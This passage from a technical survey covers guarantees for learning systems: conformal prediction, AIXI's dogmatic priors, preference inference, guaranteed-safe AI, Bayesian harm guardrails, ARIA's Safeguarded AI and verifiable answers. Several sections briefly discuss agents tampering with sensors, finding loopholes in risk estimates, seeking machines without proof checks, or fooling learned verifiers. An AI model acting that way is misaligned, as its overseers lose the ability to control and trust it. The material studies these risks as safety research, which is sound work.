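To prove the guarantee, first note that α can't go far outside the interval from 0 to 1. Below 0 the range contains everything, so it can't miss and α rises. Above 1 the range is empty, so it must miss and α falls. No step is longer than γ, so α always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the steps over T days gives

final α = 0.1 + γ(0.1T − number of misses)

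The left side is bounded, so the number of misses has to stay close to 0.1T. Rearranging,

|share of misses − 0.1| ≤ (0.9 + γ)/(γT)

Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 in their experiments, which makes the right side 181/T. After 10,000 days, the share of misses is between 8.2% and 11.8%. The proof makes no assumption about where the temperatures come from or whether the model is any good.

The guarantee applies to the average, not to any particular day. With γ = 0.005, an adversary who chooses the temperatures can cause 23 misses in a row from the start before α drops below 0. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for a modified method over shorter stretches. These are bounds on coverage only if we assume that the chance of a hit changes smoothly with α.

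In practice, the original adaptive method did well on share prices. Gibbs and Candès forecast how much prices would move, and show four of the 12 stocks they examined, on which a fixed α of 0.1 clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose price movements in the 2008 financial crisis fell outside the fixed method's ranges. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's hit rate stayed within the variation expected from random misses on 10% of days.

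### Answering "anything" and "nothing"

But the theorem doesn't require the ranges to be useful. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a forecaster can get the right coverage by "cheating". It answers "any temperature" on nine days out of ten and "no temperature" on the tenth. The share of misses is then always within 1/T of 10%, a much tighter guarantee than 181/T, although the answers contain no information about the pump.

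A poor choice of step size γ turns adaptive conformal inference into almost the same thing. With γ = 10, if the first range is a hit, α rises from 0.1 to 1.1 and the next range is empty. That miss lowers α to −7.9, and the range contains every temperature for the next eight days, until α returns to 0.1. If the first range is a miss, α falls to −8.9 and nine such days follow. Either way, the method gives an informative range on only one day in ten, yet the bound in the theorem improves from 181/T to 1.09/T. Gibbs and Candès warn that large steps make the ranges swing between too small and too large, but you can't tell this from the coverage guarantee.

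Bastani and colleagues respond by requiring the right coverage for each threshold separately, where the threshold is the distance that sets the width of the range. The cheating forecaster fails this test because it has 100% coverage on the "any temperature" days and 0% on the others. Their algorithm passes even when an adversary picks the data. It also gives the right coverage within each group chosen in advance, such as night shifts or old pumps. For a threshold used on n days within a group, the coverage error shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

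A regret bound doesn't necessarily rule out useless ranges. The usual loss here is pinball loss, which at 90% coverage is 0.9 for each degree by which the range falls short of the true temperature and 0.1 for each degree by which it extends past it. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) observe in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* that low regret on this loss doesn't guarantee coverage when the data are adversarial. For example, a range that falls short by a thousandth of a degree every day has almost no loss but never contains the true temperature.

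They show that a stricter measure, swap regret, does work. It compares the learner with the best replacement for each threshold it used. Under mild smoothness conditions, low swap regret is equivalent to the right coverage at each threshold. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) shows that low linearized regret implies overall coverage, but the cheating forecaster already has that. Linearizing replaces each day's loss with a straight line of the same slope, so a narrow miss counts as much as a wide one.

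None of these results directly limits how wide the ranges are. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, compares them with the shortest fixed range that would have contained 90% of the outcomes. If the outcomes arrive in random order, an algorithm can use ranges no longer than that, and its shortfall in coverage shrinks to zero over time. (Both limits ignore ranges below some minimum width.)

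On arbitrary sequences, shorter ranges lead to more misses. If the outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and widths below w don't matter, keeping the ranges within μ times the best length multiplies the number of misses by a factor of order log(1/w)/log μ. For w = 1/1,000 and μ = 5, this ratio is about 4.3, so a target of 10% misses could become about 43%, up to a constant factor. Srinivas also proves that no algorithm can do substantially better, and that no single algorithm is best for both random and arbitrary orders.

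Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, give up the guarantee for every possible record and assume that each day's data are independent of the rest, though the distribution may drift. Each day's range then has a definite probability of containing the answer, given the past and any random choices the method has made. They add up the distances between these probabilities and 90%. The cheating forecaster adds 0.1 on each of nine days and 0.9 on the tenth, so its total grows by 1.8 every ten days. When the model is trained in advance, their algorithm keeps the total within a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any method can guarantee. This measure seems closer to what users mean by a 90% range.

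### Good predictions and bad actions

Bayesian mixtures have excellent guarantees as predictors, but an agent that acts on their predictions can still do badly. Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to a mixture over all computable environments, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under that mixture. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some choices of prior weights make AIXI behave very badly.

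They construct what they call a dogmatic prior. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ, and pick any computable policy, for instance "always pull the left lever". Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but pays nothing forever after the agent first departs from it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a small number c, the new mixture is

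ξ′ = ½ν + (c/2)ξ

While the agent keeps pulling the left lever, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. For c = 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that pulling the right lever would end all reward. It therefore values the right lever at less than 0.01. If the left lever pays 0.02 and the right one would pay 1, the agent pulls the left lever forever.

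The new mixture predicts almost as well as the old one, ξ. It gives every history at least 1/200 of the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss is at most about 7.6 bits higher. The agent's estimate of how much reward its own policy earns converges to the truth. Its false belief concerns only the lever it never pulls. Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing.

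Other priors cause other problems. An indifference prior makes every action look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy in the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved the result for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter later proved it for every policy. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that gives the policy high reward and the rival none from the moment their actions differ.

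These priors are strange choices, and Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind them are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. With c = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to simulate the standard one. A program that simulates the dogmatic machine on the standard one mostly has to describe the policy and c, so a dogmatic machine with a simple policy such as "do nothing" could still pass. The proposal also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

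A better reply is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts as if it were the true one. Sooner or later such an agent would try the right lever. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every computable environment. But it has to explore with actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also reach this kind of optimality by falling into a trap, because after that no action is much better than any other.

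In some environments, the agent can always get from any state to any other. Hutter's earlier results show that a Bayesian agent ends up acting as well as possible if it knows it is in such an environment and looks further and further ahead. This theorem is useful for a game that can be restarted, but much less useful for a pump that can explode, because the agent can't undo an explosion.

### When every candidate is wrong

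Bayesian learning can also go wrong with an ordinary prior if the hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fit curves to simulated data under the standard assumption that the noise is equally large everywhere, when in fact it varies. As the sample grows, the posterior (the weights after updating) keeps moving to worse models with more parameters.

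de Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, show a simple version. The true curve is a flat line at zero, and each point is the line plus some noise. They then move half of the points to exactly (0, 0). The flat line is still the best curve and is among the candidates, and half of the data now lie exactly on it. Even so, the Bayesian learner returns a wavy curve that follows the noise.

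The regret bound for mixtures still holds here, because it concerns log loss and not the shape of the curve. Suppose many wavy curves all pass through (0, 0) but disagree elsewhere. Their average forecast is narrow at that point and wide everywhere else, which matches the data better than any single curve with constant noise. A mixture of bad curves can therefore have lower log loss than the best curve. The mixture may satisfy someone who only wants probability forecasts, but it gives the wrong answer about how y depends on x.

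Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, and chooses η from the data. With η = 0.5, each observation counts half as much as usual, so the learner is slower to settle on a wavy curve. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) proves that, for a suitable η, the posterior concentrates around the best approximation in a common family of regression models. This result holds even if the noise assumption is badly wrong, provided that very large values are exponentially rare. Grünwald and van Ommen confirm in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* that SafeBayes can't handle some wrong models.

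### Working out what somebody wants

For a machine that learns goals from people, a reasonable output is the goal they have. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether behaviour alone can reveal that goal. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. A pair fits if p(R) is what the person does.

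Suppose Ann eats a biscuit every afternoon. She may like biscuits and be good at getting what she likes, she may hate them and be so irrational that she always does what she hates, or she may want nothing and act purely out of habit. Every reward function fits her behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns what Ann does.

More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what Ann would do in every situation. The learner also can't limit its regret much without assumptions about the planner. Whatever it decides to do on Ann's behalf, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible.

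Solomonoff induction deals with a similar excess of hypotheses by favouring short programs, and one might try the same here. Suppose the shortest description of Ann's behaviour takes a million bits. Every pair that fits must take at least about a million bits, because one can compute her behaviour from the pair. Three useless pairs come close to this minimum:

- a planner that always returns Ann's behaviour, with a reward of 0 for everything
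- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Ann does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever Ann does and 0 for anything else

Simplicity can't separate Ann's real preferences from their opposite either. Let (p, R) be the pair that describes her correctly. Define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function it receives and then does what p would do. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour, since the two reversals cancel, and it takes only a few more bits to describe. All the pairs give the same forecast of Ann's behaviour, but a machine that tries to help her by maximizing −R does what she wants least.

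The argument depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. In a contrived language, the correct pair could have a one-bit description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the useless ones, citing examples of how intricate human bias is, such as that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. R and −R are almost equally simple whether or not this conjecture is true.

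Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A learner could use such assumptions too. The usual one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often. This rules out the absurd pairs, but it treats mistakes as random, and people's mistakes follow patterns. If Ann puts off her tax return every year and pays the fine, a learner that assumes she is noisily rational may conclude that she enjoys fines. Armstrong and Mindermann think a more promising approach is to start from noisy rationality and let the learner adjust the planner to fit what people do. Someone still has to choose the starting assumption, and they cannot tell from any record of Ann's behaviour whether it is correct.

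### Safe in the long run

*Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a forum post, argues that even if somebody solved that problem and built a learner that correctly understood what counts as evidence about human values, the learner wouldn't be safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1. A learner that can learn almost any goal must respond to some sequence of observations by concluding that people would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a positive probability that they will flip exactly the bits needed to write that sequence into the record.

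The argument applies even if L(D) = S(D) for every record. If the observations were genuine, the conclusion might be the right one to draw, since 0.01 is a sensible estimate from 98 real days without a failure. But the record is false, and nothing in it shows this. According to the post, the learner should eventually be safe, because over a long time bit flips make up only a tiny share of the data, and a competent learner should be able to allow for them.

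The post's writer is happy to accept the risk from cosmic rays and doesn't claim that it is serious. If 100 particular bits had to flip, and each did so independently with probability 10^(−12), the probability of all 100 flipping would be 10^(−1200). So the argument rules out a probability of exactly 1, but not one so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter. Asymptotic safety is a very weak property, because a system that causes a disaster in its first year and none afterwards is asymptotically safe.

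One commenter objects to the title on similar grounds, arguing that the post shows that a particular kind of guarantee is missing, not that asymptotic safety is the best one can prove. Given a learner that understands evidence about values, the commenter expects a PAC-style bound to be possible, at least in simple environments. Under such a bound, the system would be within ε of the best behaviour by time T with probability at least 1 − δ. The comment doesn't include a proof.

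Another commenter describes a worked-out alternative, delegative reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent acts for itself only if it is confident that a human advisor might have taken the same action, and otherwise lets the advisor decide. The advisor must never make an irreversible mistake and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. Under these conditions, in environments with finitely many states, the agent's expected performance approaches the best possible as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. The commenter has also extended the result to advisors who make irreversible mistakes with small probability.

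This is a much better guarantee than asymptotic safety because it limits the damage done while the agent is learning. That limit depends on the advisor meeting the conditions, and whether a given person meets them is an empirical question.

### Betting on mathematical statements

At least one precise criterion does imply a long list of reasonable properties. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) study how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The learner's record is the list of theorems proved so far, which grows every day. The learner outputs a probability for every statement in a formal language.

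The criterion treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents. The criterion requires, roughly, that no trading strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the market prices "this program's output is 0" at 70 cents and "this program's output is 1" at 60 cents. At most one of these can be true, so a trader who sells one share of each receives $1.30 and pays out at most $1, for a sure profit of at least 30 cents. If the learner made the same mistake for one program after another, the trader could keep repeating the trade and profit without limit. So a learner that meets the criterion must eventually stop making such mistakes.

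Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties in this way. The learner assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if no fast method predicts the digits. It recognizes patterns in what programs do long before it could run them, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. In the limit, its beliefs are logically consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues also construct a computable algorithm that meets the criterion. Their specification therefore implies reasonableness without listing each of these properties.

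The criterion only requires prices to become reasonable eventually. A finite number of badly priced days gives a trader only a finite profit, so a learner could price every statement at 50 cents for the first million days and still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor, and that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't decide which questions to work on. They present it as a theoretical account of good reasoning, not as something to run.

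A learner that approximates an ideal one doesn't necessarily meet the criterion either. Suppose its prices are always within one cent of the ideal learner's, but never above 99 cents. Each day a trader can buy a share in a new statement that already has a proof, paying at most 99 cents and collecting $1. The trader's profit grows by at least a cent a day without limit, so the learner fails the criterion. The same is true for any fixed error of this kind, however small. Some of the properties still hold within a margin of error. For example, in the limit, the learner's prices for two statements that can't both be true add up to at most $1.02.

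## How could the reasonableness of an output be proved?

Proving that an output is safe or useful requires a precise definition of "safe" or "useful". If safety or usefulness depends on the world, the proof also requires a description of the world. Engineers can try to prove in advance that everything the system does will be acceptable, or they can leave the learner unverified and require a proof for each output.

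### A specification, a world model and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the more ambitious plan. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
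- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

Without a world model, a proof can cover only outputs, for example that a gearbox controller never chooses "shift down" in first gear. With one, it can cover outcomes, such as whether the gearbox breaks. In its strongest form, the claim is

for every record D, every outcome that the world model allows after L(D) is acceptable

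Suppose a learner decides once an hour whether the drain valve of a water tank should be open. The specification is that the water never rises above 100 cm. According to the world model, the level rises by at most 5 cm an hour with the valve closed and never rises with it open, and the sensor is accurate to within 2 cm. Engineers add a rule that forces the valve open whenever the sensor reads 90 cm or more.

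If the valve is closed, the sensor read less than 90 cm, so the level was below 92 cm and stays below 97 cm until the next decision. If the valve is open, the level doesn't rise. A tank that starts below 97 cm therefore stays below 97 cm, whatever the learner does at lower readings. The proof depends completely on the world model, but not on how the learner works. If a storm raises the water 20 cm in an hour, the tank can overflow even though the theorem is still true.

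This world model sets limits on the inflow without predicting it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by listing things each person might do and checking the specification against all of them.

They also rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, through causal models that experts have checked, to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the opinions of human judges to a complete formal account of everything people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs that a person can read. They say a strong guarantee requires at least a verification method that can determine, after a finite time, how much of the system's possible behaviour it has covered.

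The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99% would require justifying an ε of about 0.00001.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that some specifications are very hard to write. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. A specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop tracking it once a system optimizes for that measure.

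### An older list of obstacles

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) had already described why such proofs are difficult. A conventional verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. Learning complicates all three, and the tools and design methods also need to change. The table pairs each obstacle with the paper's proposed response.

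| Obstacle | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| Nobody can list everything in the environment that matters | Find the assumptions the proof needs, and monitor them while the system runs |
| Nobody can specify what a learned component should do | Specify the behaviour of the whole system |
| The system is complex and changes as it learns | Build simpler models of it that include its uncertainty, and have it explain its predictions |
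| Existing tools mostly answer yes or no, and scale poorly | Develop randomized and quantitative methods |
| Engineers lack a method for building learning systems that are correct by design | Use the specification during training, and combine proofs with checks at run time |

Specifying the whole system often helps. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but it is easy to require that a car keep a minimum distance from every object. The hard part is then the proof, which must show that the car keeps its distance even when its image classifier makes mistakes.

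Monitoring helps only if there is time to react. In the tank example, a monitor could raise an alarm when the water rises by more than 5 cm in an hour. If the level jumps from 89 to 109 cm between two readings, the alarm comes too late. A model that allows any possible inflow doesn't work either, because then no rule keeps the tank safe. Seshia and colleagues warn that for a car in city traffic, such broad models would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

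### Bounding the probability of harm

A world model can also be a list of theories, each weighted by its probability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use such a list in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to decide whether an agent may take a proposed action. Each theory gives probabilities for what the agent will observe and for whether the action causes harm. Bayes' rule updates the weights as observations arrive.

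Averaging the theories' estimates can hide a danger. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is right. If nine of ten members call an action harmless and the tenth says it will certainly cause harm, the average probability of harm is 10%. But if the tenth is right, the true probability is 100%. The committee's highest estimate is never below the true probability, because one member's theory is right. In a large committee, though, at least one member will predict harm from any given action, so the guardrail has to ignore members whose theories fit the data badly.

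One method sorts the theories by weight, from highest to lowest, and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then allows an action only if the probability of harm is below some limit under every remaining theory.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δw, where w is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail keeps the true theory at all times. When it does, the highest estimate of the probability of harm among the remaining theories is at least the true probability, for any action.

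The proof uses the Bayesian mixture ξ from earlier. After a record x, the true theory τ has weight wτ(x)/ξ(x). This weight falls below δw only if the ratio ξ(x)/τ(x) rises above 1/δ. When the data come from τ, the ratio starts at 1 and its expected value never increases. The probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of turning $1 into $100. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight always stays at or above δw, which is more than α, so the guardrail keeps τ.

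The theorem covers data that depend on the agent's own actions, but not every record, because an unlucky sequence of observations can make the true theory look implausible. It also assumes that the true theory is on the list with positive weight, that the list is countable, and that the computer calculates the weights exactly. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler rule that uses only the theory with the highest product of weight and estimated harm eventually works. The theorem doesn't give the number of examples this takes.

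This much caution can rule out useful actions. With 1,024 initially equally likely theories and δ = 0.01, α must be below about one in 100,000. A theory with a weight of one in 50,000 can then block an action that is safe under all the others.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that repeatedly pulls one of a machine's ten levers. A hidden pattern, one of 1,024 possible, sets the levers' average rewards, and the machine explodes if a single reward is too high, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

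The limit on each action's risk matters too. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%.

The data may also record harm incorrectly. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. With a small α, the guardrail probably keeps both. If the true theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with them.

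For realistic theories, nobody can calculate the weights exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, but leave open how to correct for its errors. They also ask how to stop the agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate. This seems to be the most serious gap, because an agent that searches for permitted actions with high reward will tend to find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

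### Do such proofs reach the world?

A proof is about symbols, and many engineers doubt that it can guarantee anything about physical events. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked software for the Perseverance Mars rover. The check covered faults in the program, but a short circuit could still have ended the mission.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is true, and it helps the tank's owner, who knows to watch the inflow, the valve and the sensor. But any guarantee based on the model holds only if the model is right.

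A second objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly whether a new virus would harm people, one might have to simulate a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Modelling misinformation looks even harder, because the effect of a chatbot's answer depends on who reads it and what they do with it.

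Supporters of the approach reply that a proof rarely needs a full simulation. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring never gains energy, so one can prove a limit on how far it swings without calculating its path. The tank proof works the same way. Critics answer that nobody has found comparable shortcuts for a brain or a large neural network.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weak because the AI needs to find only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover every relevant consequence of everything the AI might do. The AI's own world model may also be as hard to read as its weights.

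The best reply to critics is that supporters proposed narrower properties than the ones critics attack. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. Proving that a synthesizer never prints a sequence on a list of dangerous ones doesn't require simulating a body, because the claim is about strings of letters. Even with such a proof, the machine could still print an unlisted dangerous sequence.

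This reply covers only part of the plan. The same paper also suggests limiting how dangerous newly discovered molecules can be, and it describes a diagnostic system whose world model includes the human body. The objection applies fully to both. Even when only computers are involved, it is much easier to prove that a program does what its owner wants than to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's software.

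Predictions also require data about the present state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from observations, with generous allowances for uncertainty. The amount of data could be enormous. In 2024, researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, the whole brain would require 1.4 billion terabytes. A proof can need far less data if rough limits are enough. The tank proof, for example, requires only that the water start below 97 cm.

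Finally, a proof applies to a design, so a buyer also has to know that the physical machine matches it. Supporters propose sensors that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has no similar way to tell which model is answering.

### Objections from a maker of testing tools

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used testing library Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several but argues that its advocates claim too much. He says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing tools, and that treating its rounded numbers as exact real numbers would make the conclusions irrelevant.

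A short proof shows that linear regression finds the best-fitting line for any number of coefficients, so size alone isn't the obstacle. Proofs about a language model are difficult because nobody knows a comparably simple description of what its weights do. However, the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. In the tank example, the proof is about the rule that overrides the learner. The objection, though strong against proofs about a large network, is therefore much weaker against proofs about a safeguard around it.

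Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people ask directly what could go wrong and why. For the tank, the two approaches are almost the same, since writing the model means asking how fast the water can rise. For a general-purpose assistant, his advice seems better, because people can list specific threats long before they can model everything the assistant might affect.

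Finally, he criticizes the proposal to have AI write verified software instead of building generally capable AI. He likes the software but doubts that it can replace machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is best. He also thinks that AI tools will not remain mere tools, because someone can turn one into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and sending the answer to a robot.

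Supporters answer that the robot should refuse any command without a proof that the command obeys the rules. This check would constrain the agent even if nobody understood the agent. But it protects only machines that have it, and an agent could look for machines without it.

### The change of plan at ARIA

Dalrymple tried to put these ideas into practice as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which has nine teams working on applications. One Oxford team wanted to verify AI that manages business processes. Another planned safety specifications for learned agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

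The programme also included work on mathematical tools and on an AI workflow that would use them. Dalrymple stopped the competition for building that workflow shortly before applications closed. In a November 2025 interview with ARIA (2025), he said he did so because he expected to reject every applicant, since ordinary progress in AI seemed likely to supply many of the same capabilities soon. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists this part of the programme as cancelled.

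In 2026, the programme is concentrating on the tools. ARIA has moved the main focus of the applications to cybersecurity and also mentions microelectronics as a likely early use. According to ARIA, Dalrymple has become a technical advisor. Nora Ammann, the programme director, sets out the updated plan in *Safeguarded AI*.

The method suits cybersecurity better than power grids or hospitals, because much of the relevant world consists of programs that follow exact rules. But it still requires assumptions about hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines running them.

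Dalrymple has become less hopeful about the larger goal. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that in January 2026 he thought the science needed to make advanced AI reliable probably wouldn't arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He said the next best option is to control and limit the damage.

### Checking the answer instead of the learner

A much older idea is to make the learner justify each answer. A certifying algorithm returns evidence with each answer, and a simple checker tests whether the evidence proves the answer correct, so only the checker needs to be verified.

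This can establish approximation for some learners. Suppose a learner fits a linear model by choosing weights v that minimize

f(v) = average squared error on the record + λ|v|²

where λ is a positive number that penalizes large weights. The specification S(D) is the minimizer v*. The function f is bowl-shaped, and at a distance d from v* its gradient has length at least 2λd. Therefore

|v − v*| ≤ |gradient of f at v| / (2λ)

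The checker calculates one gradient. If λ = 0.1 and the gradient has length 0.002, the weights are within 0.01 of the ideal ones. It doesn't matter whether the learner found them by careful optimization or by luck, and the inequality holds for every record. (The checker has to allow for its own rounding errors.)

If the checker rejects any answer it can't confirm, the learner and checker together never return a wrong answer. This guarantee covers every output, but not how often the system answers. If the learner always produced nonsense, the checker would reject all of it and the system would never return an answer.

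The method doesn't extend easily to neural networks. Their loss isn't bowl-shaped, so the gradient can vanish at settings far from the best ones, and nobody knows a general way to prove with little computation that no better setting exists.

### Provers that may cheat

In an interactive proof, the checker can also ask questions. Suppose you are colour-blind and someone claims that two balls have different colours. You hide the balls, secretly decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask whether you did. If the balls are identical, the other person can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So 20 correct answers in a row would make you confident that the balls differ, even though you can't see the difference.

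*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to training. A client with little data wants to know whether a model from an untrusted company is nearly the best in its class. The client can estimate the model's error rate from a few fresh examples. But if the error rate is 17%, the client still doesn't know whether another model in the class would have done much better.

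A decision stump calls a patient sick if a protein level is at most t. The company could prove its claim about a stump by naming one level, say 5. Suppose 15% of the population are sick with levels of 5 or more, and another 15% are healthy with levels of 5 or less. A stump with t below 5 calls everyone in the first group healthy, and a stump with t at 5 or above calls everyone in the second group sick. Every stump is wrong at least 15% of the time, so one with an error of 17% is within two percentage points of the best. To check the 15% bound, the client only has to estimate the sizes of the two groups.

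Goldwasser and colleagues prove that checking a model takes much less data than learning one for some classes, and almost as much for others. The client rejects a bad model with high probability, no matter how the company cheats. But a model counts as good if its average error is low, so the guarantee doesn't cover any particular patient.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, want a guarantee for each answer. They train a model to return an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that it is correct. Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the model can answer 6 and add the equation

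6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84

The verifier checks the equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the equation's right side, which is 6, so it can't be larger than 6.

An ordinary small transformer found the right divisor almost every time but gave no proof. After training on examples of accepted proofs, the model proved its answer for about 60% of inputs. Additional training, with the verifier's decisions as feedback, raised this to 78%. Training on examples that also included the intermediate steps of the calculation gave 96%. These percentages are averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas the verifier's protection covers every input. No model, however trained, can make it accept a wrong divisor. (Verifiers that ask random questions have a small chance of being fooled on each input.)

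For most tasks, nobody knows how to write such a verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train the verifier as well, by having it question more powerful but untrusted networks. They test this on a toy graph problem and on judging whether computer code is correct. In theory, an ideal verifier trained this way accepts only right answers. But the only evidence for an actual trained verifier is its average accuracy on test problems, and a prover may find arguments that fool it.

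### When the checker is learned

Language models often write out their reasoning step by step, and developers would like to check those steps automatically. *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies what a checker can learn from examples of correct and faulty reasoning. The easiest goal is a low error rate on problems and solutions from the same source as the training data. The usual PAC argument applies, and its guarantee is an average over those problems and solutions.

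A low average error rate is not enough if someone searches for the checker's mistakes. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one faulty solution in 1,000. If a model submits 10,000 faulty solutions, about ten will pass on average, and training the model to satisfy the checker may raise that number. A sound checker never accepts a faulty solution, so searching longer does no harm.

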